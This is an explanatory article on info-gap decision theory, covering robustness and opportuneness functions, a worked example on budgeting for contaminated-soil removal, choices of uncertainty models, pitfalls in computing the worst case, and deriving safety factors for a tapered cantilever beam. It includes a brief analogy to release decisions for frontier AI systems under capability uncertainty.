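# Info-gap robustness analysis for choosing safety margins under severe model uncertainty

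## Safety margins when no probability model is trusted

Info-gap decision theory is a method for making decisions when people have a best estimate of some quantity but cannot reliably say how wrong it may be. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, developed it from work on engineering problems, and other researchers have since applied it to conservation, energy planning and economics. An "info-gap" is the difference between what people know and what they would need to know to decide reliably. The method measures how much error a decision can tolerate and assigns no probability to any error. Because safety margins exist to absorb error, the method is a natural candidate for setting them when statistical data are scarce.

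Suppose an engineer is choosing a steel beam for a floor. Her best estimate of the largest load in a year is 100 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The stress in the steel is proportional to the load, and the beam she is considering starts to yield, or bend permanently, at 150 kN. The 100 kN is her nominal estimate, usually written ũ, which is the best available value of the uncertain quantity and the point from which she measures error. Her system model is the rule that converts a load into a stress. Her performance requirement is the worst outcome she will accept; here, the steel must not yield. Her safety margin is the difference between the load she allows on the beam and the load at which she expects it to fail, here 50 kN. Engineers often express this margin as a ratio called a safety factor, here 150 to 100, or 1.5.

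An engineer can judge whether a beam with a safety factor of 1.5 is safe only if she knows how far the true load might exceed her estimate. The factor is generous if the load might exceed the estimate by a fifth, but the beam may well fail if the excess might be four-fifths.

### Three states of knowledge

If she has enough load records from similar floors to trust a probability distribution, she can calculate the chance of failure directly. For example, if the largest yearly load follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 15 kN, it exceeds 150 kN about one year in 2,300. She can compare that rate with the failure rate the building's owner will tolerate. If she can also put a value on each outcome, she can choose the beam with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

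An engineer may know the limits of a load but not how likely the values between them are. For example, a floor may have to hold tanks that weigh 80 kN empty and 140 kN full, when nobody knows how full the tenants will keep them. She can't calculate a failure probability from these limits, but she can still use worst-case methods. Interval analysis converts the range of loads into a range of stresses. Robust optimisation looks for the design that performs best in the worst case within a prescribed set. Majidi, Mohammadi-Ivatloo and Soroudi (2019), in *Application of Information Gap Decision Theory in Practical Energy Problems*, classify methods for handling uncertainty by what the user must know beforehand. Probabilistic techniques need the probability density of the inputs, while robust optimisation needs a set that always contains the true value.

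The general rule behind worst-case methods is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst case is best. To choose between two beams for loads from 80 to 140 kN, an engineer using maximin finds the load in that range at which each beam performs worst, then picks the beam that performs better at its worst load.

Under severe uncertainty, a decision maker trusts no probability distribution over the relevant errors, and in the hardest cases she has no trustworthy bound on them either. For example, a floor may have to carry a new kind of machine whose maker estimates the load at 100 kN, and nobody can say how far off that estimate is. Other writers call this deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso recount in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (2010) that Knight, in 1921, separated the probabilistic risks that people can insure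 against from a "true uncertainty" without probabilities. They also point out that maximin is little help when the decision maker cannot specify the worst case.

She could invent a bound, but her answer would then depend on it. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a machine-learning paper on choosing actions while an adversary interferes, similarly objects that robust optimisation requires the user to fix the radius of the uncertainty set, a choice that greatly affects performance. The paper's alternative needs only a threshold for acceptable performance, and one version of it selects the action that stays above the threshold out to the largest radius. Info-gap analysis likewise starts with a performance requirement and finds how much uncertainty each option can tolerate while still meeting it.

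The two approaches are more similar than this suggests. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) notes that, in related methods for uncertain distributions, fixing the size of the set and fixing the target can lead to the same family of solutions under suitable conditions. In practice, the approaches differ in which number the decision maker has to supply. An engineer can usually name the stress at which her steel yields, but often not the largest load it will ever face.

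Real cases do not always fit neatly into one of these states. Schwartz and his co-authors concede that even a throw of the dice becomes radically uncertain if one looks closely enough at the dice and the table, and that an expert's forecast of a baseball season means more than a child's. Someone therefore has to judge how severe the uncertainty is, and can err in either direction. An engineer who declares severe uncertainty too readily discards statistics that she should have used. Info-gap analysis allows for mixtures of these states. In Ben-Haim's short account, the Technion's *What is Info-Gap Theory?*, the uncertain item can be a single number, such as a drag coefficient, or the tail of a probability distribution whose middle the analyst trusts.

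### The temptation to assume a distribution

*Lecture Notes on Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2017) uses an example from John Maynard Keynes to reject the principle of indifference, the common rule of treating every possibility as equally likely when nothing is known about their probabilities. Suppose we know only that a material's density lies between 1 and 3 grams per cubic centimetre. If every density in that range is equally likely, the probability that the density is at least 1.5 is 3/4. But we can state the same knowledge as a volume per gram between 1/3 and 1 cubic centimetre, and a density of at least 1.5 then corresponds to a volume of at most 2/3. If every volume in that range is equally likely, the probability of the same event is 1/2.

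Ben-Haim concludes that ignorance is not probabilistic. The example seems to support a narrower conclusion, that one particular method of turning ignorance into probabilities fails. The contradiction does not arise for someone who has real grounds for a particular distribution or is willing to use several distributions at once.

His other objection matters more for safety margins, because the failures that a margin guards against all lie in the tail of the distribution. Analysts fit a distribution to ordinary events and then use its tail to estimate how often rare events occur. If they choose the wrong form, the tail can be badly wrong even where the fit to ordinary events is good. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has fatter tails. If the beam's load follows it instead of the normal distribution, with the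 same mean of 100 kN and standard deviation of 15 kN, the chance of a load above 150 kN rises from one year in 2,300 to about one in 190. Twenty years of records would often be too few to distinguish the two distributions.

### Satisficing, and what Ben-Haim added to it

An engineer who gives up on probabilities cannot maximise expected utility, so she needs another standard for a good decision. Info-gap theory takes its standard from Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s for settling on an option that is good enough. Simon's decision maker sets an aspiration level and sorts options by whether they reach it. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalises this idea and stresses that an outcome's exact utility then matters less than whether it reaches the aspiration level.

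Simon defended satisficing because the human mind has limited capacity. He thought an ideal reasoner, without that limit, would still maximise. Schwartz and colleagues argue that extra thinking power does not help when the information needed to support probabilities does not exist. Under this kind of uncertainty, they therefore defend satisficing as a standard for ideal reasoners too.

Several beams may all be good enough at the nominal estimate, and satisficing alone does not rank them. In *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (2000), Ben-Haim presented his method for choosing among such options as one specific implementation of Simon's concept. The decision maker sets the least acceptable outcome, then maximises the error she can tolerate by choosing the action that guarantees that outcome over the greatest range of uncertainty. This is usually called robust satisficing.

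An engineer following this rule may reject the option with the best predicted outcome. Lecture slides from the Technion (2017) compare a new design with the state of the art. The new design has the faster estimated recovery after a load, but the engineer does not know the error in the estimated load or the true shape of either design's recovery curve. Based on the predictions alone, she should pick the new design, but she may decide otherwise after working out how much error each design can tolerate.

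Ranking options by robustness requires no probabilities, but whether the ranking is a good guide can depend on them. Schwartz and his co-authors imagine a student who wants to study field biology and is choosing between Brown, which has three relevant professors in their example, and Swarthmore, which has one. Brown can lose more professors before the choice turns out badly. But this comparison guides the student well only if departures are about as likely at both places, and they might not be if all three Brown professors were close to retirement. *Tough enough?* (2022), a philosophical assessment of robust satisficing as a norm for long-term policy, raises the general worry that the norm's appeal may depend on the probabilities its users have set aside. The paper focuses on Robust Decision Making, a related method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND research institute,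 but the worry also applies to info-gap analysis. Defenders of robust satisficing themselves say that greater robustness goes together with a greater probability of an adequate outcome only under specifiable conditions. Where those conditions fail, a design can be fragile against the errors that occur even though it is very robust against others that never happen.

### From mechanical reliability to a general theory

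Ben-Haim developed the general theory from practical measurement and design problems. A 1985 book of his dealt with assaying material that is distributed unevenly through a sample. *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics* (1990), written with Isaac Elishakoff, covered the behaviour of mechanical systems under uncertainty, and *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences* (1996) covered reliability. Engineers had traditionally studied reliability in terms of the probability that a system would accomplish its mission. Ben-Haim objected that much of the uncertainty comes from unfamiliar environments, new materials and new uses of old technology, as he summarises on the Technion's *Mechanical Reliability* page. A probability distribution can describe such uncertainty but may be hard to verify. In the 1996 book, he asked how wrong the models and data could be before a design stopped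 meeting its specification.

The reception was friendly but fairly cautious. In a review, Emil Simiu of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommended the approach as "a possibly useful complementary tool" for selected problems in structural reliability. Ben-Haim reproduces the review among his endorsements.

In *Information Gap Decision Theory* (2001), Ben-Haim extended the same reasoning beyond mechanics to project management, economics, environmental management and medical decisions. A second edition appeared in 2006. By then conservation biologists had adopted the method. Schwartz and his co-authors list a 2005 preservation programme for an endangered species and a 2007 study of timber harvesting that competes with a city's need for water. Energy planners also became heavy users. Majidi and colleagues reviewed work on electricity retailers, who buy at variable prices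 and sell at a fixed one. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks* (2026), Xiong, Boskos and colleagues adapt the method to local power grids with uncertain renewable generation and demand, and let the sets of possible values grow unevenly above and below the estimate. On his website, Ben-Haim also lists medicine, national security and climate change as fields of use.

These lists show that analysts in many fields have found the calculation feasible. It is much harder to establish whether their decisions turned out better than the alternatives, not least because the analysts assumed in every case that nobody knew the odds.

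### What the analysis answers, and what it leaves open

Info-gap analysis measures how wrong an estimate can be before a decision stops meeting its requirement. For the beam, this takes one division. The load can exceed the estimated 100 kN by half before the steel yields, so the beam tolerates a fractional error of 0.5. Ben-Haim calls the unknown size of the error the horizon of uncertainty, h. The robustness, ĥ, is the largest h at which the decision still meets its requirement in every case. A general formula extends this to systems with many uncertain quantities. The theory also defines opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a much better outcome possible, but it is of little use for choosing a safety margin.

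The info-gap robustness calculation uses no probabilities and assumes no worst case. Schwartz and his colleagues give the example of sea level, where the best estimate might be a rise of 1 cm per decade, with no indication of how wrong that figure is. A planner can still work out how much faster the sea could rise before a given policy fails, without having to judge how fast it will actually rise.

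The method does not estimate how large the error really is. The beam's tolerance of 50 per cent is the same whether the maker's figure is off by 5 per cent or by 90. In Ben-Haim's model, the analyst knows neither the horizon of uncertainty nor where the true value lies within a given horizon. Deciding whether 50 per cent is comfortable therefore requires other evidence, perhaps how far similar estimates missed in the past. The analysis also measures every error from the nominal estimate, and critics such as Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, dispute whether a figure that may be badly wrong should be the reference point.

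Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, face a harder version of the engineer's problem. Nobody has a validated capability model for these systems. Such a model would predict what a system will be able to do in use from what its developer can observe before release, such as the computing power used in training and the scores on tests, and people would have checked its error against enough earlier systems to trust it. Instead, the developer has a test result, which corresponds to the expected load, and a judgement about the level of capability at which serious harm becomes likely, which corresponds to the failure load. The result may understate what the system can do, because a more skilled or more patient tester might have drawn out more, and no trusted distribution describes the shortfall. The developer must still decide about release before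 knowing more. i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas* (2019) describes the same bind for innovation in general, where people must make decisions before they have the understanding they need. The engineer with the beam is better off in one respect, because she doubts only the load and can trust both the rule that turns load into stress and the figure of 150 kN at which the steel gives way, whereas an AI developer has reason to doubt the equivalents of all three.

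## How to compute an info-gap robustness curve

The engineer needed only one division to find how much error the beam could tolerate, because only the load was in doubt and the stress was proportional to it. Most problems take longer but follow the same steps. The analyst writes a system model, sets a performance requirement, chooses a nominal estimate and builds nested sets of possible values around it. She then finds the worst outcome in each set. The robustness, ĥ, is the size of the largest set whose worst outcome still meets the requirement. A robustness curve plots ĥ against the requirement, showing how much more error she can tolerate if she relaxes it.

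Suppose a town council has to clear contaminated soil from a building plot. A surveyor estimates ten truckloads, but nobody will know the true amount until the digging is over. Under option 1, the council's own crew removes the first five loads as part of its normal work, and the council pays a haulier $2,000 for each further load. Under option 2, a contractor removes all the soil for $4,000 plus $1,000 a load.

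### From the system model to the worst case

The system model gives the cost of each option for any number of truckloads, u. In thousands of dollars, option 1 costs 2(u − 5) if there are at least five loads, and option 2 costs 4 + u. In a larger problem, the system model may be a simulation that runs for hours, but it serves the same purpose.

The requirement here is a budget limit, K. The council can start the analysis before settling on a figure for K. Ben-Haim (2001), in *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, remarks that decision makers seldom make a final choice of critical value before the analysis, and often choose it together with the action, going back and forth between the two. The council does have to decide what kind of requirement it is. Ben-Haim (2008), in *Info-Gap Economics*, considers a policy maker who wants to keep an economic quantity between an upper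 and a lower limit. The robustness of a two-sided requirement is the smaller of the robustnesses on the two sides, and a policy that moves the estimate away from one limit moves it towards the other. Similarly, if a requirement must hold at every moment, its robustness is the lowest robustness at any moment.

The nominal estimate, ũ, is the surveyor's ten truckloads. The analyst builds an info-gap model around it, which is a family of sets U(h, ũ). Suppose the council knows only that the surveyor may be wrong by some fraction of her estimate. The set at horizon h contains every amount from 10(1 − h) to 10(1 + h) loads. It runs from eight to twelve loads at h = 0.2, and from five to fifteen at h = 0.5.

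Two axioms govern such a family:

- **Contraction:** U(0, ũ) = {ũ}. At a horizon of zero, the set contains only the nominal estimate.
- **Nesting:** if h < h′, then U(h, ũ) ⊆ U(h′, ũ). Every value that is possible at a small horizon is still possible at a larger one.

In the 2001 paper, Ben-Haim treated nesting as the basic axiom and contraction as one of several further axioms that most applications satisfy. His later lectures, such as *Info-Gap Robustness of a Beam with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024), present both as properties of all info-gap models. The family has no largest set unless the quantity's definition imposes one, as with a probability, which cannot exceed 1.

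The axioms make robustness a single number. Because the sets are nested, the worst outcome can only stay the same or get worse as h grows, so the requirement holds at every horizon up to some point and fails at every horizon beyond it. Without nesting, an option could fail at h = 0.3 and pass again at h = 0.4, and "the largest tolerable error" would mean little. Contraction makes the worst outcome at h = 0 the predicted one, so the curve starts at the prediction.

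For the council, more soil always costs more, so the worst case at horizon h is the top of the range, 10(1 + h) loads. Putting that amount into the system model gives a worst-case cost of 10 + 20h for option 1 and 14 + 10h for option 2.

### The robustness function

For a decision q, a loss L(q, u) and a largest acceptable loss K, the robustness is

ĥ(q, K) = max { h : L(q, u) ≤ K for every u in U(h, ũ) }.

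The robustness ĥ is the greatest horizon of uncertainty at which the loss stays within the limit for every value in the set. If the outcome is a gain, the analyst reverses the inequality and looks for the smallest gain in each set. If the option breaks the limit even at the nominal estimate, no horizon qualifies, and Ben-Haim sets ĥ to zero by convention.

In practice, the analyst sets the worst-case loss equal to the limit and solves for h. When the worst-case loss grows in a straight line, the answer has a simple form that Ben-Haim derives for linear economic models:

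ĥ = (limit − predicted outcome) / sensitivity,

where the sensitivity is the amount by which the worst outcome deteriorates for each unit of h. Option 1 has a sensitivity of 20 and option 2 a sensitivity of 10. With a limit of 16, their robustnesses are (16 − 10)/20 = 0.3 and (16 − 14)/10 = 0.2.

| Budget limit ($ thousand) | ĥ, option 1 | ĥ, option 2 | Most loads within budget (option 1, option 2) |
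|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 (over budget even at 10 loads) | 10, 6 |
| 14 | 0.2 | 0 | 12, 10 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 13, 12 |
| 18 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14, 14 |
| 22 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 16, 18 |

### Reading the curves

Each curve starts at the option's predicted cost, where robustness is zero. A council that budgets exactly $10,000 for option 1 will overspend if the surveyor has missed a single load. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing. In *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (Ben-Haim, 2024), he concludes that a better predicted outcome is not a good basis for preferring a design, because every design has zero robustness at its own prediction. That seems too strong as a general rule. The predicted cost also appears in the formula for ĥ, so a lower prediction adds robustness at every limit above it. The prediction becomes a poor guide when the options differ in sensitivity. An option with zero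 robustness may also stay within budget, since there may be less soil than the council expected.

The curves rise from zero because a larger budget leaves room for a larger error. Ben-Haim calls this trade-off the pessimist's theorem, and reads the slope of the curve as the cost of robustness. For each additional 0.1 of robustness (one more truckload), the council must budget another $2,000 under option 1 and $1,000 under option 2. The same trade-off appears in robust optimisation, where the user fixes the size of the uncertainty set beforehand. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) proves that the best value the user can guarantee never improves as the assumed level of uncertainty rises.

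The two curves cross at a limit of 18, where both options tolerate an error of 0.4. Option 1 is more robust below that limit and option 2 above it. A council that compares options by robustness should therefore switch from option 1 to option 2 when its budget passes $18,000, even though the soil and prices are the same. Ben-Haim proves that, for such linear models, the curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better predicted outcome is also more sensitive to error. If option 1 had been both cheaper at ten loads and less sensitive to error, it would have been more robust at every limit it could meet.

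A reversal can matter less than it seems to. With a budget of $22,000, option 2 has the higher robustness, but the choice affects whether the council stays within budget only if there are 17 or 18 loads. Both options are affordable up to 16 loads, and option 1 is cheaper below 14. A council that cares about how much it spends, and not just about staying within the limit, may reasonably still prefer option 1.

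In this example, though, we can justify the ranking without knowing any probabilities. Option 2 stays within $22,000 whenever option 1 does, and in two further cases, so it is at least as likely to meet the budget whatever the probabilities of the different soil conditions. Ben-Haim proves the same result for any problem with one uncertain number, a family of sets that does not depend on the decision, and an outcome that only rises or only falls as the number grows. For several uncertain numbers, he needs a further assumption about how they vary.

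### Opportuneness

The opportuneness function, β̂, measures how wrong the estimate must be before a better outcome than predicted becomes possible. For a hoped-for loss W, smaller than the predicted one, β̂(q, W) is the smallest h at which at least one value in the set brings the loss down to W. Unlike robustness, β̂ is better when it is small, because a smaller error could then bring the windfall. If the council hopes to spend just $8,000, the surveyor must be wrong by 0.1 (nine loads) under option 1 and by 0.6 (four loads) under option 2. With a budget limit of $22,000, option 2 is therefore the more robust choice and option 1 the more opportune one. In other problems the two measures improve together. According to Ben-Haim, most decision makers rank their options by robustness and then use opportuneness to fine-tune the choice.

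### Choosing the family of sets

The council's sets grew by a fraction of the estimate because that was all it knew about the error. An analyst who knows more can use a different family of sets. Ben-Haim recommends "the smallest or strictest family" that fits the available knowledge. Smaller sets contain less extreme worst cases and so give a higher ĥ, but an analyst who makes the sets smaller than her knowledge justifies will overstate the decision's robustness.

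| Info-gap model | Values allowed at horizon h | Knowledge that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional error | Within h times the estimate, on either side | An estimate, and reason to think that errors scale with it |
| One-sided interval | From ũ up to ũ + sh | The direction of the error |
| Asymmetric interval | From ũ − s₁h to ũ + s₂h | Errors in both directions, but typically larger in one |
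| Envelope bound | At each point x, within hψ(x) of ũ(x) | Where or when the estimate is least reliable |
| Energy bound | Any history whose squared deviation from ũ(t), added up over time, is at most h² | Sudden large deviations are possible, but not sustained ones |

The fractional-error model requires the least knowledge and can cover whole functions as well as single numbers. Ben-Haim's lecture notes apply it to a river into which a factory releases toxic waste. Chemical reactions and other processes remove the waste at a rate that depends on place, time, temperature and other factors. An accurate model of the rate would be very expensive, so the analyst uses the best available one and allows the true rate to differ from the estimate by up to a fraction h of it everywhere. The fractional-error model works badly when the estimate is close to zero, because the error it allows shrinks with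 the estimate. When the horizon h exceeds 1, it also allows negative values, which the analyst must rule out separately for quantities that can't be negative, such as a number of truckloads. Ben-Haim does this when he applies the model to a statistical variance.

If the surveyor has already counted ten loads on the surface and doubts only what lies underneath, any error must be an underestimate, so a one-sided interval describes her knowledge better. An asymmetric interval suits a case in which she might have overestimated by a little or underestimated by a lot. The lower half of the interval makes no difference to the budget, because less soil never produces the worst case. It does matter for opportuneness, because under the one-sided model the cost could not fall below the prediction.

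Envelope bounds apply when the uncertain quantity varies over space or time and the analyst knows where her estimate is weakest. The function ψ(x) is the relative size of the possible error at each point. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, gives two examples: a hidden load that can rest only on the left half of a beam, and a flow whose turbulence increases towards the middle. For a beam with a nominal load of zero, his formulas give about 23 per cent more robustness with an envelope that tapers to zero at both ends than with a uniform bound. An engineer can claim the extra 23 per cent only if she has reason to believe that the load near the ends is close to her estimate.

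An envelope still allows the true value to change arbitrarily fast within its bounds. If the analyst knows how fast the quantity can change, she can bound its slope. Alternatively, she can write it as a Fourier series, which is a sum of waves of known frequencies, and let only the sizes of the waves vary.

Energy bounds suit transients, such as gusts, shocks and floods, where a deviation may be very large but cannot last. "Energy" here means the squared deviation added up over time. For a linear system, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the worst case directly, even though the set contains infinitely many histories. The greatest harm that any history in the set can do is h multiplied by the system's sensitivity, a number that measures how strongly it responds over the whole period. The worst deviation is largest at the moments when the system is most sensitive. The robustness is again the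 limit minus the predicted outcome, divided by the sensitivity.

Ben-Haim uses an energy bound to compare designs for a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end that can model a radio tower, a crane or an aeroplane wing. The requirement limits how far the beam may swing, and the nominal load is a steady push that stops after a set time. An engineer can stiffen the beam to prevent vibration or add damping to absorb it. In his calculations, stiff designs tolerate large errors in the load during the push, while heavily damped designs tolerate only small errors then but much larger ones afterwards. The better design therefore depends on when the requirement applies, and if it applies throughout, he recommends combining stiffness and damping.

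Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, applied the same kind of model to a contaminated site at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. A spill lies in the soil above an aquifer that supplies drinking water, and the operators must decide what fraction of it to remove. They don't know how quickly rain and snowmelt will wash the rest down. Harp and Vesselinov's nominal estimate is that the flow of contaminant into the aquifer declines by about 5 per cent a year. Their uncertainty sets allow a single extreme event, many smaller ones or any mixture. The requirement is that the contaminant concentration at a monitoring point 20 metres away never exceeds the regulatory limit.

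They found that the tolerable error is only 0.01 when 6 per cent of the contaminant is removed, and about 0.39 when half is removed. Robustness becomes infinite as the fraction removed approaches 100 per cent, though the cost may be unjustifiable. They explain a robustness of 1 as an error of 100 per cent, or a flow up to twice the estimate. That is a little loose, because h in this model measures the deviation over the whole period, so a short burst could reach many times the estimated flow and still lie inside the set.

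If more than one family fits what the analyst knows, she can repeat the calculation with each to see whether the result depends on her choice. A Technion course outline (2025) requires a similar exercise, in which each student writes and solves one problem in three versions, with a fractional-error model, an energy bound and a Fourier model.

### What one unit of h means

With one uncertain quantity, the unit of h is easy to interpret. In the fractional-error model for the soil, h = 1 means an error of ten loads. With several uncertain quantities, the analyst has to decide how large an error in one counts as equivalent to a given error in another. In the interval model, the analyst does this by giving each quantity i a width, sᵢ, and letting it vary by up to sᵢh on either side of its estimate. At h = 1, every quantity can be off by up to its full width at the same time.

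Suppose the contractor's $4,000 fee is also an estimate. If the council gives it a width of $4,000, so that the fee and soil estimates can both be wrong by the same fraction, the worst-case cost of option 2 becomes 14 + 14h. With a budget of $22,000, its robustness falls from 0.8 to 0.57, slightly below the 0.6 of option 1. If the council trusts the contractor more than the surveyor and gives the fee a width of $1,000, the worst-case cost is 14 + 11h. The robustness is then 0.73, and option 2 is again the more robust choice.

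Doubling every width would halve every robustness and leave the ranking unchanged, but changing the ratio between the widths can reverse the ranking, as it does here. The ratio reflects the analyst's judgement of how reliable the estimates are relative to each other. She should give her reasons for it, especially because critics call such scaling arbitrary.

The interval model also lets all the errors reach their limits together. An ellipsoid model rules this out, because a large error in one quantity leaves less room for error in the others. With widths of ten loads and $4,000, the ellipsoid gives option 2 a worst-case cost of about 14 + 10.8h and a robustness of 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the interval model. An analyst might prefer the ellipsoid if past errors, plotted against each other, formed a rounded cluster. She can also tilt it if the errors tend to rise and fall together. Ben-Haim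 does this for an investment portfolio, where the ellipsoid's shape reflects which assets vary most and which move together.

### Errors of computation

The formula for ĥ requires the worst outcome in each set. If the analyst's search misses it, she will overestimate the robustness. The worst case was obvious for the council, but *A trust-region method for derivative-free nonlinear constrained stochastic optimization* (2017) points out that exact formulas exist only for simple functions. If the analyst has a nonlinear simulation whose inner workings she cannot see, she has to search the whole space of uncertain values.

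Many analysts estimate the worst case by random sampling instead. *A Largest Empty Hypersphere Metaheuristic for Robust Optimisation with Implementation Uncertainty* (2018) illustrates a worst-case cost surface by drawing large numbers of random points around each design and keeping the highest value. Sampling works with one or two uncertain quantities but can mislead badly with many. Suppose a cost is the sum of ten items, each of which can be wrong by up to one unit in either direction. The worst total error is 10, but a thousand random draws will typically find no more than about 5.7, because all ten items are rarely high at once. An analyst who relied on those draws would overstate the robustness by about three-quarters. Checking the 1,024 combinations in which every item is at its upper or lower limit would take about the same effort and find the true worst case, since a sum is always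 greatest at one of these combinations. A fixed list of scenarios carries a similar risk. The method in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) picks its worst cases from a finite grid of values, so it misses any that lie between the grid points.

Varying one quantity at a time can also miss the worst case. Ben-Haim examines the slope of the line relating inflation to unemployment, which economists estimate by dividing a covariance by a variance. Suppose an economist can accept a true slope up to twice as steep as the estimate. If only one quantity were wrong, the slope would reach that limit when the true covariance was 100 per cent larger in size than its estimate, or when the true variance was 50 per cent smaller. But if both are wrong, the slope reaches the limit when the true covariance is a third larger in size than its estimate and the true variance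 is a third smaller. The robustness is therefore 1/3, well below the 100 or 50 per cent found by varying one quantity alone.

When the exact set is too hard to search, an analyst can err on the safe side by searching a simpler set that contains it, a method described in *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a paper on structural engineering. The worst case in the larger set is at least as bad as the true one, so the computed robustness can be too low but not too high.

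Numerical error in the system model has a similar effect. *A Certified Model Reduction Approach for Robust Parameter Optimization with PDE Constraints* (2017) replaces a slow worst-case function with a faster approximation. If the approximation may understate the loss by some amount, the analyst should subtract that amount from the limit before she reads off ĥ. This can change the decision near a point where two robustness curves cross. With a budget of $18,500, the council's options have robustnesses of 0.425 and 0.45, which favours option 2. If the cost model might understate costs by $1,000, the robustnesses fall to 0.375 and 0.35, and option 1 becomes the more robust.

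An analyst can quickly check a curve by confirming that robustness reaches zero where the predicted outcome equals the limit. Harp and Vesselinov report that robustness is zero when operators remove less than about 4 per cent of the contaminant, and that the prediction meets a stricter target of 5 kilograms per cubic metre once operators remove about 76 per cent. In their model the predicted concentration is proportional to the amount left in the ground, so the two percentages imply a regulatory limit of about 5 × 96/24, or 20 kilograms per cubic metre. The paper gives the limit as 25, so at least one of the published figures seems to be wrong.

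A search for the worst case can't find one that depends on a variable the analyst left out. Harp and Vesselinov treat only the flow of contaminant as uncertain and assume that they know the speed of the groundwater, the spreading of the plume and the contaminant's decay rate. They add that information about the first two can be extremely limited, and that an analyst could extend the method to include them. Errors in the assumed values could matter a good deal. At the assumed speed of 30 metres a year, the water takes about eight months to reach the monitoring point, and at the assumed decay rate roughly half of the contaminant breaks down on the way. If it hardly decayed at all, the concentration there would be nearly twice the prediction, even if the estimate of the flow were perfect. The tolerance of 0.39 for removing half the spill covers only errors in the flow.

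## Setting an engineering safety factor from a required robustness

An engineer can set a safety factor by running the robustness calculation backwards. She decides how large an error the design must tolerate, a judgement she has to defend on grounds outside the calculation, and then solves for the design that tolerates it. For the floor beam, this takes one multiplication. In most designs, she also has to work out which dimension to change and how much the change will cost.

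### The lightest cantilever has nothing in reserve

Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, works through the problem for a cantilever that carries a load spread evenly along its length. The engineer's best estimate of the load is φ̃ newtons per metre. The length L and width w are fixed, and she chooses the thickness T(x) at each distance x from the wall. She wants a light beam with a low maximum stress, but these aims conflict.

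The load beyond a given point bends the beam at that point, so the bending is strongest at the wall and vanishes at the tip. A thicker section resists it better, and the stress falls with the square of the thickness:

σ(x) = 3φ̃(L − x)² / (wT(x)²).

The beam's mass is proportional to θ, the area of its side view. For a given θ, the engineer gets the lowest maximum stress by making the stress the same everywhere, because if one section had a higher stress than the rest, she could move material to it from the others. The formula gives equal stress only when the thickness is proportional to the distance from the tip. The best profile is therefore a straight taper,

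T(x) = 2θ(L − x)/L²,

which is 2θ/L thick at the wall and comes to a point at the tip. The stress in it is σ* = 3φ̃L⁴/(4wθ²) at every section, and no lighter beam can keep the stress that low.

Take a steel beam 2 metres long and 10 centimetres wide, with an estimated load of 2,000 newtons per metre and a stress limit of 150 megapascals (MPa). The lightest beam that meets the limit is 40 millimetres thick at the wall and has a mass of about 31 kilograms. (Like Ben-Haim's formula, this ignores the load from the beam's own weight.)

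Now suppose the true load may differ from the estimate by up to h newtons per metre at any point. More load anywhere means more bending, so the worst case is an extra h along the whole length. If the engineer sets the worst stress equal to a limit σc, the robustness of the tapered beam is

ĥ = 4wθ²σc/(3L⁴) − φ̃.

The first term is the load at which the beam reaches its limit, and the second is the load she expects. When σc equals σ*, the two loads are equal and the robustness is zero. Any uniform increase in the load then takes the whole beam over the limit at once, because every section is equally stressed.

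The zeroing property applies here too. Any beam with a predicted stress exactly at the 150 MPa limit has no robustness, whether or not its weight has been optimized. But an engineer who keeps reducing the weight until the beam only just passes will end up with such a beam.

### How much thickness to add

To regain some robustness at the same stress limit, Ben-Haim adds a uniform thickness γ to the taper. The section at the wall is then the critical one, because the extra layer is a smaller fraction of its thickness than of any other section's. The load it can carry rises with the square of its thickness, so the robustness becomes

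ĥ = φ̃[(1 + γL/(2θ))² − 1].

Ben-Haim (2016), in *Safety Factors and Info-Gap Robustness*, sets the required robustness at a fraction F of the estimated load and solves for the thickness:

γ = (2θ/L)(√(1 + F) − 1).

Setting F = 0 gives the lightest beam. To tolerate a 50 per cent overload, the engineer sets F = 0.5. The section at the wall must then be about 22 per cent thicker, because the square root of 1.5 is about 1.22. In the steel example, γ is 9 millimetres.

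Ben-Haim calls γ a safety factor, an interpretation he credits to Eli Altus, a colleague at the Technion. But γ is a thickness, and engineers usually quote a safety factor as a ratio. Here the ratio is 1.5 for the load and 1.22 for the thickness at the wall. An engineer who used to add 9 millimetres out of habit can now say how large an overload the extra thickness covers.

Ben-Haim doesn't calculate the added mass, but it follows from his formula. A uniform layer increases the beam's mass by a fraction 2(√(1 + F) − 1). For F = 0.5 this is about 45 per cent, or 14 kilograms of steel. The engineer could instead keep the tapered shape and thicken every section by 22 per cent. This gives the same robustness but adds only about 22 per cent to the mass, or 7 kilograms. The uniform layer adds twice as much mass at any value of F, because it puts as much extra steel at the tip, where the bending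 is weakest, as at the wall.

The scaled taper also weakens Ben-Haim's conclusion that "good" is preferable to "best" and that an engineer has to leave the curve of optimal designs to find a reliable one. The scaled taper is on that curve, because it is the lightest possible beam for a stress of 100 MPa under the estimated load. It is robust because its predicted stress is lower than the steel can bear. The lightest beam for 150 MPa would have no such margin if the stress limit were also 150 MPa.

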